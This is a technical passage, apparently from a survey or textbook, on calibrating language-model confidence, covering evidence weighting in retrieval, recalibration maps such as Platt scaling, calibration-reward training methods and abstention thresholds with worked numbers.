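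Liu and colleagues propose that a model should ignore irrelevant passages, and that it should rely on its own knowledge if no passage helps or if passages contradict each other. The rule for contradictions is cautious when nothing is known about the sources, but it discards evidence when something is known about them. If three independent pages each favour a claim 3 to 1 and a fourth opposes it equally strongly, together they raise even odds to 9 to 1, but a model following this rule would ignore all four.

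To teach the rules, they had each model judge every passage before stating its answer and confidence, then trained it on about 2,000 of its own responses. Averaged over four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the results were:

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Rules added to the prompt | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Training on answers and confidence only | 0.41 | 0.65 |
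| Training with passage judgements | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Putting the rules in the prompt achieved about half of the reduction in calibration error, but only training with passage judgements also improved discrimination. An ECE of 0.30 is still poor. One reason may be that Liu and colleagues sampled several responses to each question and trained on the one whose confidence best matched its own grade. If a model is right half the time, this can select a lucky answer with near-certain confidence. SuffiCE avoids the problem by averaging over all ten answers.

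### Measuring the strength of each passage

Other methods give each source a numerical strength and combine the numbers. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) and *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) use Dirichlet distributions, which treat evidence like the hospitals' counts of right and wrong answers. *BayesRAG* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ranks combinations of text and images from the same document. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) filters passages by their search scores.

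| Method | What it treats as evidence strength | What the researchers checked that strength against |
|---|---|---|
| NOVA | A judgement of whether each passage answers the question | The known type of each passage |
| EvidentialRAG | Scores from a small language model that reads each passage | Human rankings of evidence in 100 passages |
| ERA | Outputs of two trained classifiers | Labels for whether the model knows the answer and whether the passages contain it |
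| BayesRAG | Similarity to the question, multiplied by fixed trust values | Only the resulting retrieval and answers |
| Geissler and colleagues' filter | The search engine's score | Whether the passage came from the right source |

None of these checks shows that answers are right 80% of the time when passages support them with a strength of 0.8. For example, human rankings can confirm that a passage clearly supports a date without showing that the date is correct.

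#### EvidentialRAG

EvidentialRAG uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets a source leave part of its belief undecided instead of dividing it all among the answers. If the evidence scores for M possible answers are e₁ to e_M:

Belief in answer j = eⱼ / (Σe + M)

Undecided = M / (Σe + M)

Suppose the possible answers are 1963 and 1964, and a passage scores 6 for 1963 and 0 for 1964. The belief in 1963 is 6/8 = 0.75, and the remaining 0.25 is undecided. An irrelevant passage scores 0 for both answers, so all its belief is undecided and the passage doesn't affect the result.

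When two passages disagree, the product of their opposing beliefs measures the conflict. The classical rule removes the conflict and scales up what remains, which can produce high confidence from sources that contradict each other. EvidentialRAG instead moves 60% of the conflict into the undecided part. Applying its formulas to passages of the strength above gives:

| Passages, in order | Belief in 1963 | Belief in 1964 | Undecided |
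|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1963, 1963, 1963 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 1963, 1964 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1963, 1963, 1964 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 1963, 1964, 1963 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The result in the second row would be the same whether the three passages were independent or copies, so the method doesn't account for duplicates. The last two rows contain the same passages in a different order, and their results differ. The system answers directly when the undecided part is below 0.35, so it would describe the disagreement in one case and simply answer "1963" in the other. Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same result in any order.

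Hossain and colleagues tested the method on questions with ambiguous or unreliable evidence. Its ECE was 0.122, compared with 0.245 for ordinary RAG and 0.154 for a system that checks and corrects its searches. The ECE rose to 0.195 when the classical rule for handling conflict replaced the method's own. The researchers acknowledge that the method treats all passages as equally reliable, whatever their source or date.

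#### ERA

ERA is meant to measure conflict between the model's memory and the retrieved passages. One classifier reads the model's activations for the question alone, and the other reads them for the question with the passages. Each spreads its belief over four cases, according to whether the model knows the answer and whether the passages contain it. ERA then combines these into two, "supported" (S) and "unsupported" (U), and calculates:

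conflict = memory(S) × passages(U) + memory(U) × passages(S)

If the first classifier puts 0.8 on "supported" and 0.1 on "unsupported", and the second does the reverse, the conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.65. Training gives more weight to examples with high conflict, unless the second classifier is too uncertain.

"Supported" covers the two cases in which the passages contain the answer, whether or not the model knows it. The first classifier isn't given the passages, so it can only predict from the question whether the search will succeed. The conflict score is therefore high when the search turns out unexpectedly well or badly, and it doesn't measure whether memory and passages give different answers.

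Shin and colleagues found that these classifiers had a lower ECE than classifiers trained with the ordinary log score in all four cases. The ECE here compares confidence with the actual type of case, not with whether the final answer was correct. With Llama 3.1 8B, ERA scored 0.60 on a combined measure of answering and declining correctly across three sets of questions, compared with 0.52 for the best alternative.

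#### BayesRAG

BayesRAG combines a piece of text, an image and a screenshot of a page. For an item whose similarity to the question is s (from 0 to 1), it assigns a belief of 0.7s to "relevant", 0.6(1 − s) to "irrelevant" and the rest to "undecided". It merges the beliefs for the three items with the classical Dempster–Shafer rule, splits the remaining undecided belief equally between "relevant" and "irrelevant", and multiplies the result by a measure of how closely the items are connected in the document.

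An item with a similarity of 0.8 has a relevance of 0.72 alone. Three such items together have a relevance of 0.91 before the last multiplication. But the screenshot can show the same text and image, so combining them partly counts the same evidence twice. The score is useful for ranking but shouldn't be used as a probability.

It worked well as a ranking method. On a set of long documents, the share of the relevant pages among the top 20 results rose from 56.6% to 76.6%. Li and colleagues also tried nine combinations of the two trust values, and the final answer scores ranged only from 61.4% to 62.6%. This makes the values easy to choose, but the answer scores provide little evidence about which values are right.

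#### Filtering by search score

Geissler and colleagues use questions with known sources to set a threshold that 90% of correct passages exceed, then discard every passage below it. This technique, conformal prediction, guarantees that about 90% of correct passages will pass, provided that new questions resemble the old ones. They also say it guarantees that a passage above the threshold is 90% likely to be correct, which doesn't follow. If 90 of 100 correct passages and 180 of 900 incorrect ones pass, only a third of the passages that pass are correct.

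The filter improved answers on some datasets and made them much worse on others. The share of answers that agreed with the reference rose from 53.0% to 59.5% on questions for experts, but fell from 65.3% to 49.7% on one set of financial questions. On the financial questions, the search engine often failed to find the correct passage, so the correct passages used to set the threshold were unrepresentative. A search score therefore needs testing on each new collection before it is used to select passages for the model.

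### Testing whether confidence follows the evidence

An engineer can test a finished system by changing one part of the evidence at a time, sampling several answers before and after, and comparing the change in accuracy with the change in confidence.

| Change to the evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Add an unrelated passage | Confidence rises although accuracy doesn't |
| Repeat a passage, exactly or in other words | Confidence rises with each copy |
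| Replace the decisive passage with an unhelpful one of similar length | Accuracy falls but confidence doesn't |
| Add a passage that supports a different answer | Accuracy falls but confidence doesn't |
| Put the same passages in a different order | Confidence changes although accuracy doesn't |

With ten answers before and ten after, the measured change in accuracy for one question can have a standard error as large as 0.22, so the comparison needs many questions. It also needs both the average mismatch between the changes in confidence and accuracy and the correlation between them. Kimi K2.6's success on MIMIC changed by 0.1 or less between about three quarters of the pairs of evidence states. Its stated confidence had a slightly smaller average mismatch than SuffiCE (0.182 against 0.188), largely because it moved only about half as much. Its correlation was also lower (0.25 against 0.47),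 which shows that it followed the evidence poorly.

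## Correcting confidence by recalibration and by training

A model's confidence is often wrong in a consistent way, such as 95% confidence on answers that are right 80% of the time. Recalibration corrects this without changing the model. The engineer uses graded answers to fit a map from raw to corrected confidence, then applies it to new answers. Training changes the model itself so that its raw confidence is more accurate. It takes far more compute and can make the answers worse, but it can also improve how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which recalibration can't.

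### Four recalibration maps

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the raw confidence c by a constant T:

ln(c′/(1 − c′)) = (1/T) × ln(c/(1 − c))

If T is above 1, every corrected value c′ is closer to 0.5 than the raw one. Platt scaling has a second constant, which shifts all the log-odds up or down:

ln(c′/(1 − c′)) = a × ln(c/(1 − c)) + b

The engineer chooses the T, or the a and b, that give the best log score on the graded answers. A confidence of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so the engineer first clips a stated 100% to a value slightly below it.

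Histogram binning sorts the answers into bins by raw confidence and uses the share of correct answers in each bin as the corrected confidence. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It starts with the share of correct answers at each raw confidence and merges neighbouring values wherever the higher confidence has a lower share.

The table shows all four maps fitted to the 200 answers from the earlier sections:

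| Raw confidence | Right | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Binning or isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 of 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 36 of 60 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 20 of 40 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Brier score (0.2253 before) | | 0.2028 | 0.2026 | 0.2020 |

Here T is 2.26, a is 0.49 and b is −0.12. Binning and isotonic regression give the same results because the share of correct answers already rises with confidence. If 28 of the 40 answers at 0.50 had been correct, isotonic regression would have merged them with the 60 answers at 0.80 and given both groups 64/100 = 0.64.

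Scoring the maps on the answers used to fit them makes them look better than they are, especially the one in the last column, which has three free values. Maps with more free values also need more data. With these 200 answers, the corrected value for a raw confidence of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.02 under temperature scaling, 0.04 under Platt scaling and 0.06 under binning. A bin with 80% accuracy needs about 180 graded answers to bring its standard error down to 0.03, so ten such bins need about 1,800. The simpler maps need fewer answers because they assume a particular shape for the curve, and they will be wrong where the true curve has a different shape.

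Temperature scaling also can't move a confidence from one side of 0.5 to the other, which matters when a model is usually wrong. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that solved only 3.3% of a set of maths problems. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE from 0.841 to 0.516, and even a confidence of 0.5 on every answer would have left an ECE of 0.467. Platt scaling can correct such a model because b can shift all its confidences below 0.5.

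Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, compared the four maps on five open models and three sets of questions. They used three sources of confidence, including how sure an answer's wording sounds to a panel of language models. The table gives their average calibration error, a version of ECE for confidence that has a spread as well as a mean:

| Map | Wording of the answer | Token probability | Agreement among samples |
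|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.262 | 0.267 |
| Platt scaling | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| Histogram binning | 0.110 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.114 | 0.090 | 0.065 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.080 |

Using any map made far more difference than which map was used. Platt scaling was best or tied for best on every source, but its lead over binning was at most 0.005. Yeh and colleagues also found isotonic regression unstable when there were few graded answers. One likely reason is that a step at either end of the fitted curve may contain only right or only wrong answers, which gives a corrected confidence of exactly 1 or 0. Platt scaling is therefore a sensible default for a few hundred graded answers.

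### What a map can't fix

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive coefficient a keep answers in the same order of confidence, so they leave AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression can create ties but can't otherwise change the order. In the comparison by Yeh and colleagues, confidence taken from an answer's wording had an AUROC of 0.50 on the SQuAD 2.0 reading questions, which is chance. Recalibrating such a signal can at best replace every confidence value with the overall accuracy.

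A map fitted on one task can also fail on another. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* fitted an isotonic map to Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA, where the model was right 73% of the time. The map lowered the ECE there from 0.178 to 0.013. On three other sets of factual questions, where accuracy averaged 26%, the same map lowered the ECE only from 0.542 to 0.274. The model still stated high confidence on these harder questions, but it was right less often at the same stated confidence than on TriviaQA.

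Yeh and colleagues found that recalibration maps transfer best between tasks with a similar amount of overconfidence. The wording of the answers was overconfident by 5 points on MMLU, 29 on SQuAD 2.0 and 36 on TruthfulQA. When the researchers reworded the answers to match the corrected confidence, a map fitted on TruthfulQA lowered the error on SQuAD 2.0 by 0.149, slightly more than the 0.137 from SQuAD 2.0's own map. A map fitted on MMLU lowered it by only 0.066. But an engineer can't use this finding to choose a map for an ungraded task, because measuring overconfidence requires graded answers.

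### Shrinking small groups towards the overall rate

When accuracy differs between subjects at the same stated confidence, the engineer can fit a separate correction for each subject. This can improve discrimination, since it adds information about the subject that the raw confidence may lack. But some subjects will have only a few graded answers, so their measured accuracy will be very noisy.

Precision weighting shows how far to trust each subject's own record. Suppose that 80% of all the answers stated at 95% are right, and that the true rates for individual subjects vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 0.10. A subject's rate measured on n answers then has a sampling variance of about 0.15/n, where 0.15 is 0.80 × 0.20 minus 0.10². The weight on the subject's own rate is its share of the total precision:

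w = (n/0.15) / (n/0.15 + 1/0.10²) = n/(n + 15)

The overall rate gets the remaining weight:

| Subject | Right | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 108 of 120 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Law | 26 of 40 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Pharmacology | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| A new subject | No record | None | 0 | 0.80 |

The corrected values for law and pharmacology are almost equal, although their measured rates are 15 points apart, because eight answers are weak evidence that pharmacology is much worse than average. The calculation is the same as for the two hospitals, except that it starts from a Beta(12, 3) belief about each subject's accuracy instead of treating every accuracy as equally plausible. The standard deviation of the corrected value is 0.09 for pharmacology and 0.06 for law.

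The engineer can estimate how much the subjects truly differ by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of their measured rates. If the result is zero or negative, there is no sign of a difference, and every subject should get the overall rate. With only four or five subjects, this estimate is very rough.

### A reward for correct answers and honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to state better numbers. The model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, called RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), gives each response its correctness minus the squared error of its confidence:

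R = y − (p − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), as in the proof for the Brier score. The expected reward is therefore:

q − (p − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (p − q)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating p as its confidence. Its expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the most likely answer is still the best one to give. If the Vistula has a 70% chance of being right and the Oder 30%, their expected rewards with honest confidence are 0.49 and 0.09. Answering "the Vistula" with 100% confidence lowers the expected reward to 0.40.

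The log score breaks this arrangement, although it is also a proper scoring rule. If the reward is correctness minus the log score, an honest model can expect:

q + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward with squared error | Expected reward with log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
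| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log score, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right earns more by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

With the log score, giving correctness a larger weight doesn't solve the problem. As q approaches zero, the expected penalty shrinks more slowly than q, so whatever the weight, some answers are so unlikely to be correct that they have a lower expected reward than a deliberate error. With the squared error, a weight of 1 is the smallest that prevents this at every q. An engineer who wants to use the log score can bound the penalty by limiting confidence to between 0.01 and 0.99, and give correctness a weight of at least ln 99 ≈ 4.6.

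The log score is also safe if training can no longer change the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) based its reward on the log score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested this method by first training a model to answer correctly, then training only its confidence.

The RLCR reward increases little with early progress on questions that the model nearly always gets wrong. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.1 when correctness is the only reward. Under RLCR, raising the chance from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17.

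### What RLCR achieved

Three later papers each report results for models trained with a reward for correctness alone and for models trained with RLCR. Each cell of the table gives the figure for correctness alone first, then the figure for RLCR.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finlay and colleagues, 7B model, maths | 78.9%, 78.6% | 0.211, 0.092 | 0.50, 0.75 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B model, maths | 83.3%, 82.6% | 0.162, 0.029 | 0.53, 0.81 |
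| *On the Pitfalls*, Qwen3-8B, eight maths sets | 64.2%, 65.3% | 0.315, 0.145 | 0.73, 0.82 |
| *On the Pitfalls*, same model, eight other sets | 43.9%, 44.0% | 0.515, 0.312 | 0.64, 0.69 |
| Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Qwen3-8B, maths | 70.6%, 68.2% | 0.199, 0.159 | 0.78, 0.83 |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, code | 58.1%, 55.3% | 0.182, 0.075 | 0.75, 0.82 |

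RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination in every row, so it did more than lower all the confidence scores. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that RLCR does not reduce accuracy. The first four rows are consistent with that, but Fan and colleagues measured accuracy losses of two to three points.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained with a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. This is the RLCR reward in expanded form. On factual questions, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8% and ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166, clearly better than the 0.230 the model would get by always giving its accuracy as its confidence.

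### Why training gets stuck on a few numbers

A model can learn only from the confidence values it tries. *On the Pitfalls* sampled responses from three models before this kind of training and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on a question, but states 95% confidence in 99 responses out of 100 and 40% in the other one. If training uses groups of eight responses per question, only about 8% of the groups will include a response that states 40%. In the rest, all eight responses state 95%, so the reward can't favour a lower confidence.

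The paper proves that, in general, the push that training gives to a confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states that value. In the example, the push towards 40% is about 25 times weaker than it would be if the model stated the two numbers equally often.

Qwen3-8B's AUROC didn't rise during this training, but it was still higher than the untrained model's on the final tests. However, the trained model's confidence barely followed difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two maths sets, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

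The remedy in *On the Pitfalls* is CalibSFT, a round of training on examples before reinforcement learning starts. The model writes 50 responses to each question, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's grade (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 70% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 0.85 and a wrong one 0.35. The researchers then pick equal numbers of responses for each target value, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns confidence from all the selected responses but reasoning only from the correct ones.

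Starting RLCR from the CalibSFT model lowered the ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on the maths sets and from 0.312 to 0.182 on the non-maths sets. The same start also improved ECE and AUROC for the four other reinforcement learning methods tested. But CalibSFT without reinforcement learning lowered AUROC on the non-maths sets from 0.66 to 0.61, so the examples alone did not teach the model to recognise its errors on new kinds of question.

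### Training on all the confidence values at once

*ConfTuner* (2025) avoids having to wait for a rare number to appear. It takes the probability that the model gives to each confidence level and averages the squared errors:

loss = Σ P(level) × (level − y)²

If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence level closest to q. Every level contributes to the loss on every training example, which removes sampling noise. But the update to each level is still proportional to its current probability, so a level that the model almost never states becomes more likely only slowly.

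Fan and colleagues dropped the written number altogether. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H for high and L for low, and uses their raw scores at a fixed position after the answer:

c = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_H − z_L))

This has the same form as P(True), but training teaches the model what the two tokens mean. The confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and is the same each time the model reads the same text. A sampled number adds its variance to the expected squared error. For example, a model that states 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half has an expected Brier score 0.04 worse than one that always states the average, 0.7.

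The training target for c is halfway between the answer's grade and the share of right answers in its group. This is another form of shrinkage, since a single grade of 0 or 1 is a very noisy measure of a probability. However, the target pulls the confidence towards the question's average even when the model can identify a particular answer as right. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the best confidence under this target isn't calibrated in general.

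In a single training run on maths, CREDO had an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.93, while RLCR averaged 0.159 and 0.83 over three runs. CREDO's confidence had 372 usable cut-off points, compared with 15 for RLCR's. To test how much of CREDO's advantage came from its continuous output, Fan and colleagues replaced RLCR's written number with the average over all the digits it might have written. RLCR's AUROC rose to 0.85, but its ECE stayed at 0.16, so the training mattered as well as the output. CREDO's main practical drawback is that users who see only the model's text get no confidence number unless the developer's software calculates and displays it.

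### Teaching a model to state a probe's score

To give users the benefit of a probe without access to the model's activations, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* uses the probe only during training:

1. The model writes 20 responses to each TriviaQA training question, with its reasoning, answer and confidence.
2. The probe scores each response, and a program replaces every confidence number in the text with that score.
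3. A second language model discards responses whose wording no longer fits, such as "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35.
4. The researchers train the base version of the model on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

In one response, the model named York instead of Glasgow as the first British city to be European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The probe gave York 66%, so the method puts a confidence of 66 in the training text, both in the reasoning and after the answer, but doesn't correct the answer.

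The table compares this with other ways of correcting Qwen3-14B's stated confidence. All the methods were fitted or trained on TriviaQA, and the last three columns are averages over three other sets of factual questions.

| Method | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets | Brier score, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.72 | 0.468 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.71 | 0.236 |
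| Training on the measured success rate | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.75 | 0.220 |
| *ConfTuner* | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.82 | 0.136 |
| Training on each response's probe score | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.78 | 0.147 |
| Training on the question's average probe score | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.79 | 0.141 |

On TriviaQA, isotonic regression did about as well as the best trained model. On the other sets, training did better than recalibration. Always stating the original model's accuracy on each of those sets would give a Brier score of about 0.17. The recalibrated numbers did worse than that, while *ConfTuner* and both versions of probe training did slightly better.

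ConfTuner had the best AUROC and Brier score on the other sets, in a single run. But it trains only the final confidence number, which can then contradict the reasoning. About 22% of responses also stated a confidence within the reasoning. In 28% of these, ConfTuner's final number differed from the earlier one by more than 20 points. With probe training, this happened in 0.1% of cases.

Surprisingly, probe scores made better training targets than measured success rates, even though the success rates were closer to the model's true accuracy on the training questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* tested two mixtures to find out why. Targets that combined the probe's ranking of the responses with the values of the success rates gave an ECE of 0.145 on the other sets, while the opposite combination gave 0.233. The ranking therefore accounts for most of the gain. This is probably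 because the probe's ranking is based on information already in the model's activations, so the model can learn a general rule for reproducing it. Some differences in success rate are not reflected in the activations, and the model can only memorise them question by question.

A model trained on a probe's outputs also learns to miss the errors that the probe misses. In a multiple-choice test, when the model chose the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options, the probe's confidence averaged 0.67 and the trained model's confidence also stayed high.

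### Asking before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues train a model to state both its chance of solving a problem, P(IK), and the chance that its finished answer is right. Their method, CALIBER, compares the confidence stated before reasoning with the share of all sampled responses that are right. It compares the confidence stated after the answer with that answer's grade. SuffiCE, which trains confidence across evidence states, also uses a success rate as its target.

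At first, the confidence stated before reasoning collapsed to a handful of values. Training compares responses to the same question, and these all had the same target and nearly the same early confidence, so their rewards for early confidence barely differed. The rewards for correctness and for the later confidence varied much more and outweighed these small differences. The researchers solved this by first training only the early confidence, for 400 of the 500 steps with the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 with the 30-billion one.

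They trained another version with the two targets swapped to check whether matching each confidence to its own target matters. The table gives the ECE of the confidence stated after the answer. All the training used maths problems, while GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model and questions | RLCR | CALIBER | CALIBER with swapped targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, maths | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
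| 7B, GPQA | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.128 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.529 |
| 30B, maths | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.130 | 0.025 | 0.143 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.437 | 0.399 | 0.536 |

Matched targets gave a lower ECE in every test outside maths. On those tests, the smaller model's stated confidence rose by an average of 5 points from the first statement to the second when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong, so the reasoning had a small effect on the second statement. Better calibration didn't always make the confidence informative, though. On GPQA, the smaller model's Brier score was 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have got by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

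Another method in the same comparison, which asks for confidence only before the answer, ended up giving nearly the same number every time. With the larger model, its ECE on maths was 0.023, close to CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.51.

### When calibration training fails

Training on one kind of question can leave a model badly calibrated on another. *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on maths. The model was well calibrated on a different maths test, but had an ECE of 0.730 on factual questions from Natural Questions. Further training on those questions, without the answer key, lowered the ECE to 0.290. The target for the model's confidence in each answer was the share of its samples that gave that answer. This method works only if answers that the model gives often tend to be correct, so it will also train the model to be highly confident in any error it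 makes consistently.

The choice of training examples can also keep training from improving a model's stated confidence. In a preregistered experiment, Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence between 5% and 95%, depending on how many of ten sampled answers were right. To avoid teaching the model false answers, Cacioli planned to use only questions on which its most common answer was correct. That left 1,107 of 2,000 questions, nearly all with high targets. After training, the model's AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

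Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the original plan. AUROC rose to 0.77, while a control with shuffled targets stayed at 0.50. But accuracy was again about 7.5 points lower than before training, and the model now stated either 5% or 95% confidence almost every time. It was right on 22% of the questions where it stated 5% and 77% of those where it stated 95%. A model therefore needs examples of low confidence. CalibSFT offers one way to provide them without teaching the errors, by having the model learn confidence but not reasoning from wrong answers.

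### Choosing between recalibration and training

The engineer should start with recalibration, using a few hundred graded answers to questions like those the model will face in use. The engineer fits a Platt map on half of the answers and tests it on the other half. If the corrected confidence has a clearly better Brier score than a constant equal to the model's accuracy, and separates right from wrong answers well enough for the decision at hand, training is unnecessary.

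If AUROC is too low, the next step is to try another source of confidence, such as a probe or agreement among samples, which may better separate right answers from wrong ones. Training makes sense when no available source is good enough, or when users need the model to state a reliable confidence number in its output. It requires access to the model's weights and usually thousands of graded questions, including many that the model gets wrong. The engineer should also compare the model's accuracy before and after training.

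A trained model may still need recalibration. Yeom and colleagues trained models to judge their own solutions as right or wrong. For a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, the training raised AUROC from 0.41 to 0.64 but raised ECE from 0.101 to 0.297. Temperature scaling then reduced ECE to 0.079.

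## Using confidence to answer, abstain or ask for help

Suppose a system earns 1 point for a right answer, loses k points for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average:

p − k(1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and abstaining scores 0. If the system's answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score for answering is p − k(1 − p). This is positive when p is above k/(1 + k), so the system should answer only when its confidence exceeds that threshold. With k = 3, the threshold is 0.75.

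The rule can lose points when confidence is miscalibrated. On the 200 answers from the earlier sections, a system that uses the stated confidences unadjusted gives the 160 answers stated at 0.95 or 0.80. It gets 116 right and 44 wrong and scores 116 − 3 × 44 = −16, so it would have done better to abstain every time. The loss comes from the answers stated at 0.80, because only 60% of them are right. After recalibration, only the group stated at 0.95 is above the threshold, and the total is 80 − 3 × 20 = +20.

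| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold | Points, stated confidence | Points, recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 72 | 72 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −16 | 20 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −100 | 0 |

Recalibration changes the total only when it moves a group of answers across the threshold. At k = 3 it adds 36 points, with a standard error of about 15. The total of +20 has a standard error of 16, so these 200 answers are only weak evidence that answering is better than abstaining.

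Asking for help can be better than answering or abstaining. Suppose a pharmacist is right 95% of the time and asking the pharmacist a question deducts 0.5 points. With k = 3, asking earns 0.95 − 0.15 − 0.50 = 0.30 points on average, so the model should answer only if its confidence is above 0.825. None of the recalibrated values is that high, so the system should send all 200 questions to the pharmacist, for an expected 60 points. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives the general rule that a model should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the penalty for asking. The estimate of the expert's accuracy should come from similar questions, because questions that are hard for the model may be hard for the expert too.

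Models are poor at applying such rules themselves. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models the penalty for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100 points, and allowed them to abstain. The models answered nearly every question even at high penalties, and telling them to base the decision on their confidence changed almost nothing. When the researchers themselves applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence, all ten models scored better on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's average, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten averages were still below zero, the score for never answering. An engineer should therefore recalibrate the confidence first, then apply the threshold in software.

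### Risk-coverage curves

Raising the threshold usually makes the answers more accurate but leaves more questions unanswered. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots one against the other as the threshold changes. For the 200 answers, it has three points:

| Lowest stated confidence accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
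|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 20.0% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 27.5% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 32.0% |

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) connects these quantities to the points earned. In the scoring used here, with threshold t = k/(1 + k):

points per question = (1 + k) × coverage × (1 − risk − t)

The total is positive only if accuracy on the answered questions exceeds the threshold, but a positive total doesn't show that the system is answering the right questions. With k = 2, the threshold is 0.67, and the 160 answers with a stated confidence of 0.80 or above are 72.5% accurate and score 28 points. Dropping the 60 answers with a stated confidence of exactly 0.80 would raise the total to 40.

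Methods should be compared at the same coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that withholding answers at random lowers the number of false answers without improving any decision. Randomly withholding half of the 200 answers would reduce the number of wrong answers from 64 to about 32, but the selective risk would still be 32%.

The confidence source can greatly affect the error rate at a given coverage. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* reports that Qwen-7B's error rate at 80% coverage on difficult science questions was 36.9% using average token log-probability and 27.1% using P(True). With a 10% limit on the error rate, the model could answer 0.9% of the questions using average log-probability and 46.3% using P(True). The gap was smaller on TruthfulQA, where the error rates at 80% coverage were 44.4% and 39.5%, and summed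 log-probability had a lower error rate than either, at 37.5%.

### Bounding the error rate among accepted answers

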